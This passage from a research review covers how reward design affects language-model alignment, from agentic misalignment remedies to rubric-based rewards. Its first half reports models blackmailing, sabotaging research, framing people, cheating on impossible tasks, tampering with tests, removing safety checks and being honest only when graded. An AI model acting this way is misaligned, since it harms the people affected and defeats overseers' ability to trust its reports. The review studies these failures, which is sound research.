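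Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training the model on situations like those in the tests. They generated dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by unethical means, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which it refused to use them. They also tried a quite different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime).

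| Added training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons for it | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Examples that showed only the right action helped little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also explained the reasons worked far better. The advice data contained only chats and was much less like the tests, but with about 1/28 as much text, it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas. Training on chats can therefore carry over to agentic tasks, depending on what the chats teach.

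Another remedy was to change the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues took existing chat-based environments for training harmlessness, varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools. Agentic misalignment fell substantially, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools did not help answer them. This suggests that much of the problem came from the narrow range of training prompts rather than from what the reward measured.

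The reward may have played some part, though. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting training answers with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This reduced misalignment even less than selection by a prompted language model, which produced the 15% in the table. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for such dilemmas. If so, adding agentic prompts to reinforcement learning without changing the reward model might not have been enough.

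Kutasov and colleagues also tried to improve the behaviour the model falls back on. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning, during which alignment improved further. They take this as evidence that the rewards were not causing the misalignment. The argument is reasonable but indirect. A remedy can work without reversing the original cause, and most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning because it was quicker to repeat.

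Anthropic has tested a related method that also starts by training the model on a written specification of its values. After that, fine-tuning on simple, single-exchange conversations could improve behaviour in complex agentic settings. In a toy version, models trained on different specifications received identical fine-tuning about cheese preferences. Each then expressed the values in its own specification on other subjects, such as art and transport. How training on one kind of prompt affects behaviour on others therefore depends partly on what the model learned beforehand.

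A model can do well on the tested prompts and still be unevenly aligned. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

### Rewarding wrong answers in one subject

In the Claude case, good behaviour failed to spread from chats to agentic tasks. However, bad behaviour can spread from a narrow task to unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Earlier work had shown this with supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning can cause it too.

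Researchers trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on one subject at a time, either coding, health, law or car maintenance. A language model acting as grader rewarded vulnerable code or inaccurate advice in some runs, and secure code or accurate advice in others. The researchers then asked each tuned model 44 questions from outside its training, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

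The researchers also repeated the experiment with a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, trained without any safety data. Both versions started with a misalignment rate of 0%. The models rewarded for correct answers never became misaligned, but many of those rewarded for wrong answers did, and the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. The paper gives the exact rates only in a chart. They depend partly on when training stopped, because both misalignment and incoherence rose during training. The researchers used the last checkpoint before incoherence passed a set limit. One safety-trained model, rewarded for wrong health advice, never learned to earn a high reward and never became misaligned.

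The reward caused the change. The models rewarded for correct answers trained on equally narrow prompts and stayed aligned, so narrow prompts alone cannot explain it. But few developers would deliberately use a grader that rewards wrong answers, and such a grader differs from one that measures too few qualities. The experiment shows how far the effects of a bad reward can spread, but not how often an incomplete reward would have such effects.

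Safety training made little difference when Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of bad advice. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the policy learns from its own answers. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers the policy already gives sometimes. A model without safety training may give malicious answers slightly more often, so the grader has more of them to reward, even if they are too rare to show up on 44 questions.

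To find out why the misalignment spreads, the researchers broke GPT-4o's internal activity into many components. One component became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. In ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Training on wrong answers seems to strengthen a type of character the model learned in pretraining, which behaves badly on other subjects too. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would do well at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

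The misalignment was easy to reverse. After fine-tuning on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment rate to about 0.1%, and 120 correct answers about health lowered it to 0.5%. These repairs also used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show that a better reward would work as quickly.

### A grader that missed cheating

An experiment in the same paper's appendix bears more directly on incomplete rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model from the o3-mini family on the same programming tasks, but with different graders. One copy had a weak grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests meant to check its code, and by the end of training this copy was cheating about 80% of the time. The copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

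Both copies still had a misalignment rate of 0% on the 44 questions, but they behaved differently on other tests. The copy with the weak grader became more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. Both tendencies fell in the other copy during training. The weak grader did not increase invented answers in a further test about events after the model's knowledge ended.

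This is the clearest evidence from a large laboratory that a gap in the reward can cause uneven alignment, because both copies trained on the same tasks and only the grader differed. The result shows that a single missing check can affect behaviour outside the training tasks. It does not show that graders with many criteria work better in general, because the stricter grader caught one specific form of cheating.

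Reward hacking does not always spread so far. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained models in environments that rewarded cheating. The models came to hack rewards often but did not become broadly misaligned, and the cheating carried over only to a limited extent, mainly to tasks like those in training. These results agree with the 0% rates on OpenAI's 44 questions, although the researchers were confused by some aspects of how the cheating carried over.

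A model might also learn to look for what a grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. They gave two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about what graders reward, then compared how the copies behaved. Later checkpoints did more of what they believed graders would reward, even when users or developers wanted something else. In two tests of honesty, these beliefs affected the late checkpoint's behaviour much more than the early one's. Such a model could be honest on prompts where it expects a grader to reward honesty and dishonest elsewhere, and an ordinary evaluation might include only prompts where it expects that reward.

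### A reward for one personality

When developers apply a reward only to certain prompts, it can unexpectedly affect a model's answers to other prompts too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models for this setting with a reward for playful, nerdy style. The reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher than other answers to the same problem.

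The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, though from a much lower level without it.

OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training. It also describes a feedback loop in which answers the model writes during reinforcement learning become examples for later supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, contained many mentions of the creatures. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates direct transfer from the reuse of answers, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

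The cause was a reward that favoured an irrelevant feature, and the effect spread even though the reward applied only to a narrow set of prompts. Mentions of goblins are mostly harmless, but the case matters for the idea of giving each kind of prompt its own criteria, because a criterion that suits one prompt may also change answers to others where it is unwanted. To stop the spread, OpenAI had to remove the reward and filter mentions of the creatures out of its training data.

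The same tendency to spread could be useful if the reward is good. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues studied whether rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations improves behaviour beyond the training domains. They found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, and the gains persisted when prompts pressured the model to misbehave. Such broad gains may still be uneven.

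### What the laboratories publish

Some published results allow a direct comparison between kinds of prompt. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), gives figures for two kinds of impossible task. One involved writing code and the other operating a computer through its graphical interface. Since nobody could complete the tasks honestly, the tests measured how often the models cheated instead of admitting failure. The rates, in per cent, were:

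| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Coding, with a prompt against cheating | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Computer use | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Computer use, with a prompt against cheating | 31.6 | 3.8 |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in all four conditions. Without the prompt against cheating, the gap between coding and computer use was 21 points for Opus 4.6 and 24 points for Mythos Preview. That three-point difference could easily be chance, so it is safest to assume that the gap stayed about the same. With the prompt, Opus 4.6 cheated less on coding but more on computer use. The figures don't show whether rewards, training prompts or something else caused these differences.

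Outsiders would need to know what a reward contained to connect such results to its breadth. OpenAI says that it uses signals "from a variety of sources" and considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with its published rules for model behaviour. It does not disclose how many signals it used for GPT-4o, how it weighted them or which was primary. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI identifies the Nerdy reward but does not list the other rewards used in the same training. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these accounts whether OpenAI's models became more or less evenly aligned as the company added signals.

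## Does feedback on many criteria work better than one overall score?

Large laboratories rarely disclose what their rewards contain, so the best evidence on broader feedback comes from smaller experiments that change the reward but keep the training prompts the same. In most of these experiments, models trained with a judge given several criteria do better on average than models trained with the same judge giving one overall score without criteria. Few of the experiments check whether behaviour also becomes more consistent from prompt to prompt. The criteria also often give the judge information it would otherwise lack, which may explain some of the improvement.

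Giving feedback on separate criteria predates the use of rubrics. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues trained separate reward models for factual errors, irrelevant text and missing information, and got better long answers than with a single preference-based reward. Some of these models also scored parts of an answer instead of the whole, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from measuring more qualities.

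### A rubric against a rating from 1 to 10

Gunjal and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 scientific ones. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the simplest baseline, the judge saw only the question and the answer and gave a rating from 1 to 10. In another baseline, it also saw a reference answer. The rubric methods gave the judge an average of 7.5 criteria specific to each question.

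The team tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria from physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. The best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. The rubric method did only slightly better than a judge with a reference answer.

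Some of this gain comes from the knowledge a rubric contains. For example, one medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours, and a criterion in its rubric requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq. Without the rubric, a judge would have to know the right dose instead of just looking for that number.

A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. In every case below, the judge gave a single overall rating. In the rubric row, the model that wrote the rubric had the reference answer. The scores are percentages.

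| | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Rubric for each question | 32.0 | 35.9 |

A rubric alone added 8.1 points, a reference answer alone added 7.8, and the two together added 12.0. The first two methods are effectively tied, because if scores on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of about one point, more than the 0.3-point difference between them. Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the rating with a reference answer.

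Still, the criteria themselves seem to help. When the small model Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the tuned policy scored 31.9%, eight points higher than the policy tuned on the plain rating. A model of that size probably knows no more medicine than the judge, so extra knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the gain. A list of things to check may help the judge pay attention to them.

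However, HealthBench favours rubrics because it also scores answers against lists of criteria. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned what that judge scores highly would have done well in both. GPQA-Diamond avoids these problems, and the relative gain there was much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues report HealthBench averages overall and for five broad aspects of an answer, but these do not show whether the weakest prompts gained most.

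The paper's claim that rubrics make results less dependent on the judge has little support in the final scores. Across four judges, policies trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%, and those trained with plain ratings scored between 22.0% and 25.4%, so the spreads were similar (2.9 and 3.4 points). Rubrics improved scores with every judge, but the gain varied from 0.1 to 4.7 points.

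*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* comes closer to measuring how evenly feedback improves a model. It tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a separate checklist for each instruction and compared the result with models tuned on several other automatic rewards. Only the checklist method improved the model on all five benchmarks. The gains included 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which test whether answers meet stated requirements, and 3 points on Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult user requests. However, answers to some kinds of prompt within a benchmark could still have got worse.

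### General criteria or criteria for each question?

A rubric might work because it has several criteria or because its criteria fit the question. To find out which, Gunjal and colleagues also tried the same four criteria for every question: correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness. These did worse than question-specific rubrics, and they concluded that effective training requires criteria specific to each question, though later experiments make this conclusion less certain.

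*ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn web documents into about 100,000 questions on ten subjects, each with a reference answer and about 11 weighted criteria. It then tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on these questions with four different rewards and tested each resulting model on seven benchmarks. The last column below shows each model's largest gap behind the best of the four on any one benchmark.

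| Reward | Average of seven | HealthBench | IFEval | Average without IFEval | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 49.5 | 44.4 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 20.7 |
| General criteria | 51.8 | 46.0 | 45.7 | 52.8 | 9.2 |
| Similarity to reference answer | 46.3 | 50.1 | 10.5 | 52.2 | 44.3 |
| Question-specific criteria | 52.7 | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 8.7 |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that no reward is best on every benchmark, but argue that question-specific criteria are the most robust across them. These criteria came first or joint first on five of the seven benchmarks and had the best average. But without IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword, general criteria have the best average by half a point.

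The largest shortfalls roughly measure how even the results are across tasks. By this measure, general and question-specific criteria are about equally even, and both are much more even than the judge's overall score. But this result also depends on IFEval. Without it, the largest shortfall is 5.7 points for the overall score, 4.2 for general criteria and 8.7 for question-specific criteria, which become the least even of the four.

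General criteria such as accuracy and clarity don't mention a length limit, so it makes sense that they did worse on IFEval. Question-specific criteria did worst on HealthBench, three points below a judge with no criteria, which is harder to explain. This may be because they reward facts that happened to appear in the source document. In one medical example, an answer earns 10 points for identifying the virus HSV-1 and loses 10 for omitting a distinction between two amino acids, arginine and lysine. A physician might care much more about whether the advice is safe.

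*ARES* mainly compares a rubric of question-specific criteria with a pass-or-fail reward. The rubric raised the average score from 48.3 to 52.7, but this gain is harder to interpret because the pass-or-fail run used different questions. On HealthBench, the model trained with the rubric scored 5.4 points higher than the one trained with the pass-or-fail reward. However, a model trained on the same questions as the rubric model, but with the judge's overall score as its reward, scored higher than both.

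Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTER*, tried to improve the criteria by starting from a common stock. Experts wrote 103 reusable criteria for mathematics and 50 for medicine. For each question, a language model chose the relevant ones and reworded them to fit, and further models then edited the result. The team tuned Qwen3-8B with several versions of the reward on 5,000 mathematical problems or 4,865 medical questions. The scores, in per cent, were:

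| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | HealthBench sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 84.3 | 23.3 | 55.9 | 45.4 |
| Correct final answer only | 89.2 | 37.8 | 58.7 | – |
| Five general criteria | 87.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 47.8 |
| Criteria written independently for each question | 89.7 | 33.0 | 57.6 | 47.3 |
| Expert criteria fitted to each question, unedited | 86.9 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 48.2 |
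| Expert criteria fitted to each question, edited | 90.9 | 41.6 | 59.0 | 50.5 |

The edited expert criteria beat the general ones on all four tests, by 1.2 to 3.3 points. But the criteria that other researchers had written independently for each question did worse than the general ones on three of the four, so fitting criteria to the question was not enough by itself.

Wang and colleagues credit the expert framework, but the unedited expert criteria did worse than the independently written ones on two of the three mathematical tests. Editing them for clarity, relevance and overlap then added between 2.4 and 5.0 points. Since editing also reduced the average rubric from 4.8 criteria to 4.1, the improvement came from better criteria rather than a larger number of them.

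Even a good rubric had only a modest advantage over a plain checker in mathematics. The gain was 3.9 points on AIME 2024, little more than one of its 30 problems, and 0.3 points on OlympiadBench. The rubric reward also used a strong language model as its judge, while the checker assessed only final answers.

The general criteria may have been an unfairly weak baseline in medicine. All five suit mathematics. For example, one is about dividing a problem into cases, and another is about constraints on variables. If the medical run used the same five, it is not surprising that they did worse than physicians' criteria.

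Another advantage of reusable criteria relates more directly to evenness. Each criterion applies to many questions, so a developer can see which criteria the model keeps failing. When failures on a criterion persisted, Wang and colleagues paused reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the model on good answers from a stronger model. This raised the AIME score from 41.6% to 44.6% and the HealthBench score from 50.5% to 53.5%. It also reduced a measure of failures over the whole run by 19% to 32% on three criteria chosen at random.

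The rubric identifies behaviour the policy produces too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen, and supervised examples teach the policy that behaviour. The stronger model's answers also add information, so the gain doesn't come from the criteria alone.

Writing separate criteria for each prompt may help little on some tasks. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tuned Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A separate rubric for each prompt barely improved the stories and did not improve the plans. The story prompts differed only in their suggested topic, so the qualities of a good story probably varied little between them. Requirements vary more in instructions like those in IFEval, where one may set a word limit and the next may forbid a word. Prompt-specific criteria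 seem to help most when requirements vary like this.

### How many criteria are enough?

In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number of criteria used to tune a text-to-image model. For each prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote criteria, such as whether exactly one cat appears, and checked each image against them. The reward was the share of criteria the image met. The table gives results on the GenEval test for a model based on Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Of GenEval's six categories, counting objects was the weakest in every row and drawing a single object was the strongest.

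| Criteria per prompt | Overall | Counting | Gap between strongest and weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.2 | 45.6 | 53.8 |
| 4 | 78.7 | 46.3 | 52.8 |
| 8 | 83.3 | 54.7 | 45.3 |
| 10 | 84.7 | 61.3 | 38.8 |
| 12 | 84.3 | 61.6 | 38.4 |

As the number of criteria increased to ten, the model improved overall and became more even across categories. Going from ten to twelve lowered the overall score slightly but left the gap between categories about the same. Feng and colleagues suggest that larger rubrics include redundant or barely relevant criteria, which add noise to training. The 0.4-point difference could also be due to chance, because the paper gives only one result for each number of criteria.

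This is some of the clearest evidence that more criteria can make behaviour more even, but the test makes that result easier to get. The model already drew single objects correctly 99% of the time before training, so any improvement in counting was almost certain to narrow the gap between the two skills. The experiment also varied the number of criteria within a rubric designed partly for the test, GenEval. When o4-mini chose ten criteria from a longer list, its instructions named GenEval and reserved six or seven places for the skills it measures, such as object counts, colours and positions.

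A few criteria are not necessarily better than one score. The model scored 78.7% overall when tuned on four criteria, and 80.0% to 80.9% when tuned on each of three rewards that gave a single score. The reward that led to 80.0% improved the overall result but lowered the counting score from 45.6% to 41.6%. The best of the three raised the counting score to 52.5%, so a single score can make behaviour either more even or less even.

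Feedback on ten criteria had different effects on a smaller image model based on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Its overall GenEval score rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, but counting fell from 25.0% to 24.7%, and the gap between categories widened from 71 to 74 points. On DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, the overall score rose from 78.0 to 81.4, while a miscellaneous category fell from 84.3 to 68.0.

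Feng and colleagues attribute these failures to o4-mini, which miscounts objects in poor images. That may explain the counting result. But three other rewards that did not use o4-mini reduced the miscellaneous DPG-Bench score by a similar amount, so o4-mini's errors can't fully explain the losses. Whatever the cause, using ten criteria chosen for each prompt didn't prevent a large loss in one category.

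Part of the benefit may come from having fewer ties, because GRPO gets no training signal when all the images for a prompt receive the same score. If each image has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, four images all tie 41% of the time with one criterion, about 6% with four and about 2% with ten. Fewer ties could therefore explain much of the benefit of moving from one pass-or-fail criterion to four, but little of the further gain from moving to ten.

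In the experiments with text, adding criteria had less effect. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all but the essential criteria, the HealthBench score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. The score rose to 38.8% when they removed the labels for each criterion's importance, and stayed at 37.2% when they removed the criteria about pitfalls. In the earlier comparison, what appears to be the same full-rubric setup scored 35.9%, so differences of one or two points may not mean much.

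*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that larger rubrics consistently made a judge more accurate at predicting which of two images people would prefer. A more accurate judge should help training, but this result is for the judge alone, so it doesn't show how many criteria are best for tuning a model, or whether the extra accuracy helps on the prompts where the model is weakest.

These results don't support using a fixed number of criteria. Adding four criteria helped when they covered skills the smaller rubric had neglected, but in *APTER* a shorter rubric worked better after editing.

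### Written feedback against scores

An expert can explain what is wrong with an answer as well as score it. In the short-story experiment, Ye and Benton tested whether a reward model learns more from the full explanation than from the score. Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human expert, read each story, discussed its merits and scored it out of 100. The score could vary by 4 or 5 points if Claude judged the same story again.

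They trained two reward models on the same amount of this feedback, about 20,000 judgements at the start and 10,000 more in each later round. One learned to write the expert's full assessment, including the score, and the other learned to predict only the score. They then used each reward model to train a policy, collecting further rounds of expert feedback as the policy changed.

The policy trained with the full assessments eventually wrote stories as good as those from training directly on the expert's scores. With the score-only reward model, the expert's ratings of the stories began to fall within 200 steps in every round. New feedback brought the reward model back into agreement with the expert each time, but the policy soon found new ways to exploit it.

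In a smaller version with 3,000 initial judgements and 1,500 more per round, a reward model that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that also learned from the scores. Both recovered about 80% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

In both cases, the policy received one number for each story, so the experiment doesn't compare a policy that receives many scores with one that receives a single score. The richer feedback improved the reward model that produced that number. That reward model also wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the other gave a number directly. Writing out the reasoning might make a reward model harder to exploit even if it had learned only from scores.

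Even with full assessments, training became unstable in later rounds in the versions with less feedback. Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds. They judged the variation between runs to be small compared with the differences between methods, but still saw significant differences between runs on the same data. Their results are averages over prompts, so they don't show whether full assessments helped most with the stories the model wrote worst.

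### Better criteria or a better judge?

The quality of the judge can matter more than the criteria. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, a model that can read images and text wrote criteria from a few examples of human preferences and combined them into a single rubric for each task. Three models then judged pairs of images with and without such a rubric. Their agreement with human preferences on HPDv3, a large collection of such pairs, was as follows (in per cent):

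| Judge | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 | 78.3 |

The rubric added 1.7 to 3.7 points, while replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 3.1 Pro added 9.4 points without any rubric. In training, an image model's GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 with rubrics and judgements from Qwen3-VL-8B, and to 0.80 with those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Studies that compare a new rubric judged by a strong model with an older reward model therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the rubric. *RubricRL* has this problem because it compared o4-mini with older image-scoring models.

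Rubrics can also make a judge more consistent. Without one, the judges in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* often changed their verdict when the two images swapped places, and their preferences in the two orders differed by 30 to 35 points. Criteria that the judges produced without human examples reduced the difference to between 28 and 32 points, and criteria based on human preferences reduced it to between 9 and 10. The judging results are repeatable, since the paper reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points for judging accuracy over three evaluation runs, but those figures don't measure how much tuned policies vary between training runs.

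A capable judge may need written criteria less. When Ye and Benton put a rubric in the reward model's instructions, training Qwen3-8B recovered up to 35% of the improvement available from an expert model's scores, compared with 8% without the rubric. With Claude Haiku 4.5, training recovered about 35% with the rubric and 39% without it. Training directly on one overall score from the expert model worked best in both settings, though it used far more of the expert's judgements. A single score can therefore work very well if a strong judge considers the answer carefully before giving it.

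The fairest way to compare many scores with one is to give the same judge the same criteria and change only whether it scores each criterion separately or gives one rating for all of them. Gunjal and colleagues did this, and a single rating based on the whole rubric worked better overall than a weighted sum of separate scores. For these models, the main benefit of a rubric seems to have come from telling the judge what to look for, and scoring each criterion separately added no further benefit.

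## Can easy criteria make up for missing an important one?

In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. This may explain why the weighted sum did worse than a single overall rating in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. It could also make alignment vary from prompt to prompt, because only some prompts have one requirement that matters far more than the rest.

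### When nine criteria outweigh one

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has ten equally weighted criteria. The decisive one is telling the reader to call an ambulance. Four others concern the emergency, such as naming the warning signs, and the remaining five concern general advice about heart health. Answer A meets only the five emergency criteria, while Answer B meets every criterion except the decisive one.

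| Rule for combining the criteria | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ten | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Two groups of five, each counted only if all five hold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum, but zero if the answer misses the decisive criterion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lowest score on any criterion | 0 | 0 |

Grouping removes B's advantage but doesn't put A ahead, because B still completes the group on heart health. A gate, which is a rule that gives zero to any answer without the decisive criterion, does put A ahead. Under the lowest-score rule, the two answers get the same score because each misses something.

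A developer could also give the decisive criterion more weight, but A overtakes B only when that weight is more than five times that of each other criterion. At three times the weight, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.75. Even equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because a judge's scores for met and unmet criteria can be further apart on one criterion than on another, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

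The two rules also reward different improvements. Under the sum, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of meeting any criterion adds 0.01 to the expected reward, whether the criterion is hard or easy. Training can therefore raise the reward fastest by improving on the easy ones. With two groups of five, the same rise adds more if the policy usually meets the rest of the group. Assuming the criteria are met independently, the rise adds 0.003 if the policy meets each of the other four half the time and 0.041 if it meets each of them 95% of the time.

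### Higher coverage, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether compensation does harm in practice by tuning Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions, each with a rubric of roughly 30 criteria. The reward was the usual weighted sum, with no KL penalty. The tuned model then received two scores on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and the training did not use. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

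Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in all three training runs, to between 24.3 and 28.4. For the larger Qwen3-8B, it fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that training had improved the models.

After tuning, the 4B model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," its 10,890-character reply met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another conversation, the model wrote 2,165 characters before advising the user to call 911.

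Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300.

### Grouping the criteria

The researchers' remedy, called ProRubric, keeps the requirements of each rubric but combines them differently. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. It rewrites each group as one paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Leaving the failure clauses aside, the reward is

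$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k\tilde w_k},$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $\tilde w_k$ is their combined weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 if not. A single unmet criterion makes the product zero. In practice, the judge reads the rewritten paragraph and gives one verdict for the whole group.

One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted the question's 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the likely examinations (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer that fails to send the person for urgent care loses the 59 points for recognising the emergency but can still earn the other 174 of 233, or 75%. Points from some groups can therefore still make up for failing another,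 and here explaining the causes has twice the weight of recognising the emergency.

To see what each reward encourages, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how much the reward changed, in points out of 100. The middle column below shows the changes when the original criteria were grouped but not rewritten.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
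|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When criterion scores are summed, an answer that drops its key advice and mentions one more relevant item gains about six points. ProRubric removes this gain, but the two edits still roughly cancel out. Deleting the key advice should lower the score by more than 2.2 points, since paraphrasing alone changes it by one point.

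### Was the sum really to blame?

The researchers trained the same 4B model with several variations of the reward. Each score below is an average over three training runs, except the untrained model's.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
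| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall rating from the full list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

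Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall rating did slightly better, which fits the result from Gunjal and colleagues. The better methods all avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. They also raised coverage, so appropriateness improved without a loss in what the rubric measured.

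Even so, every one of these rewards left the model much less appropriate than it was before tuning. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the sum across groups, which still rewards adding more material.

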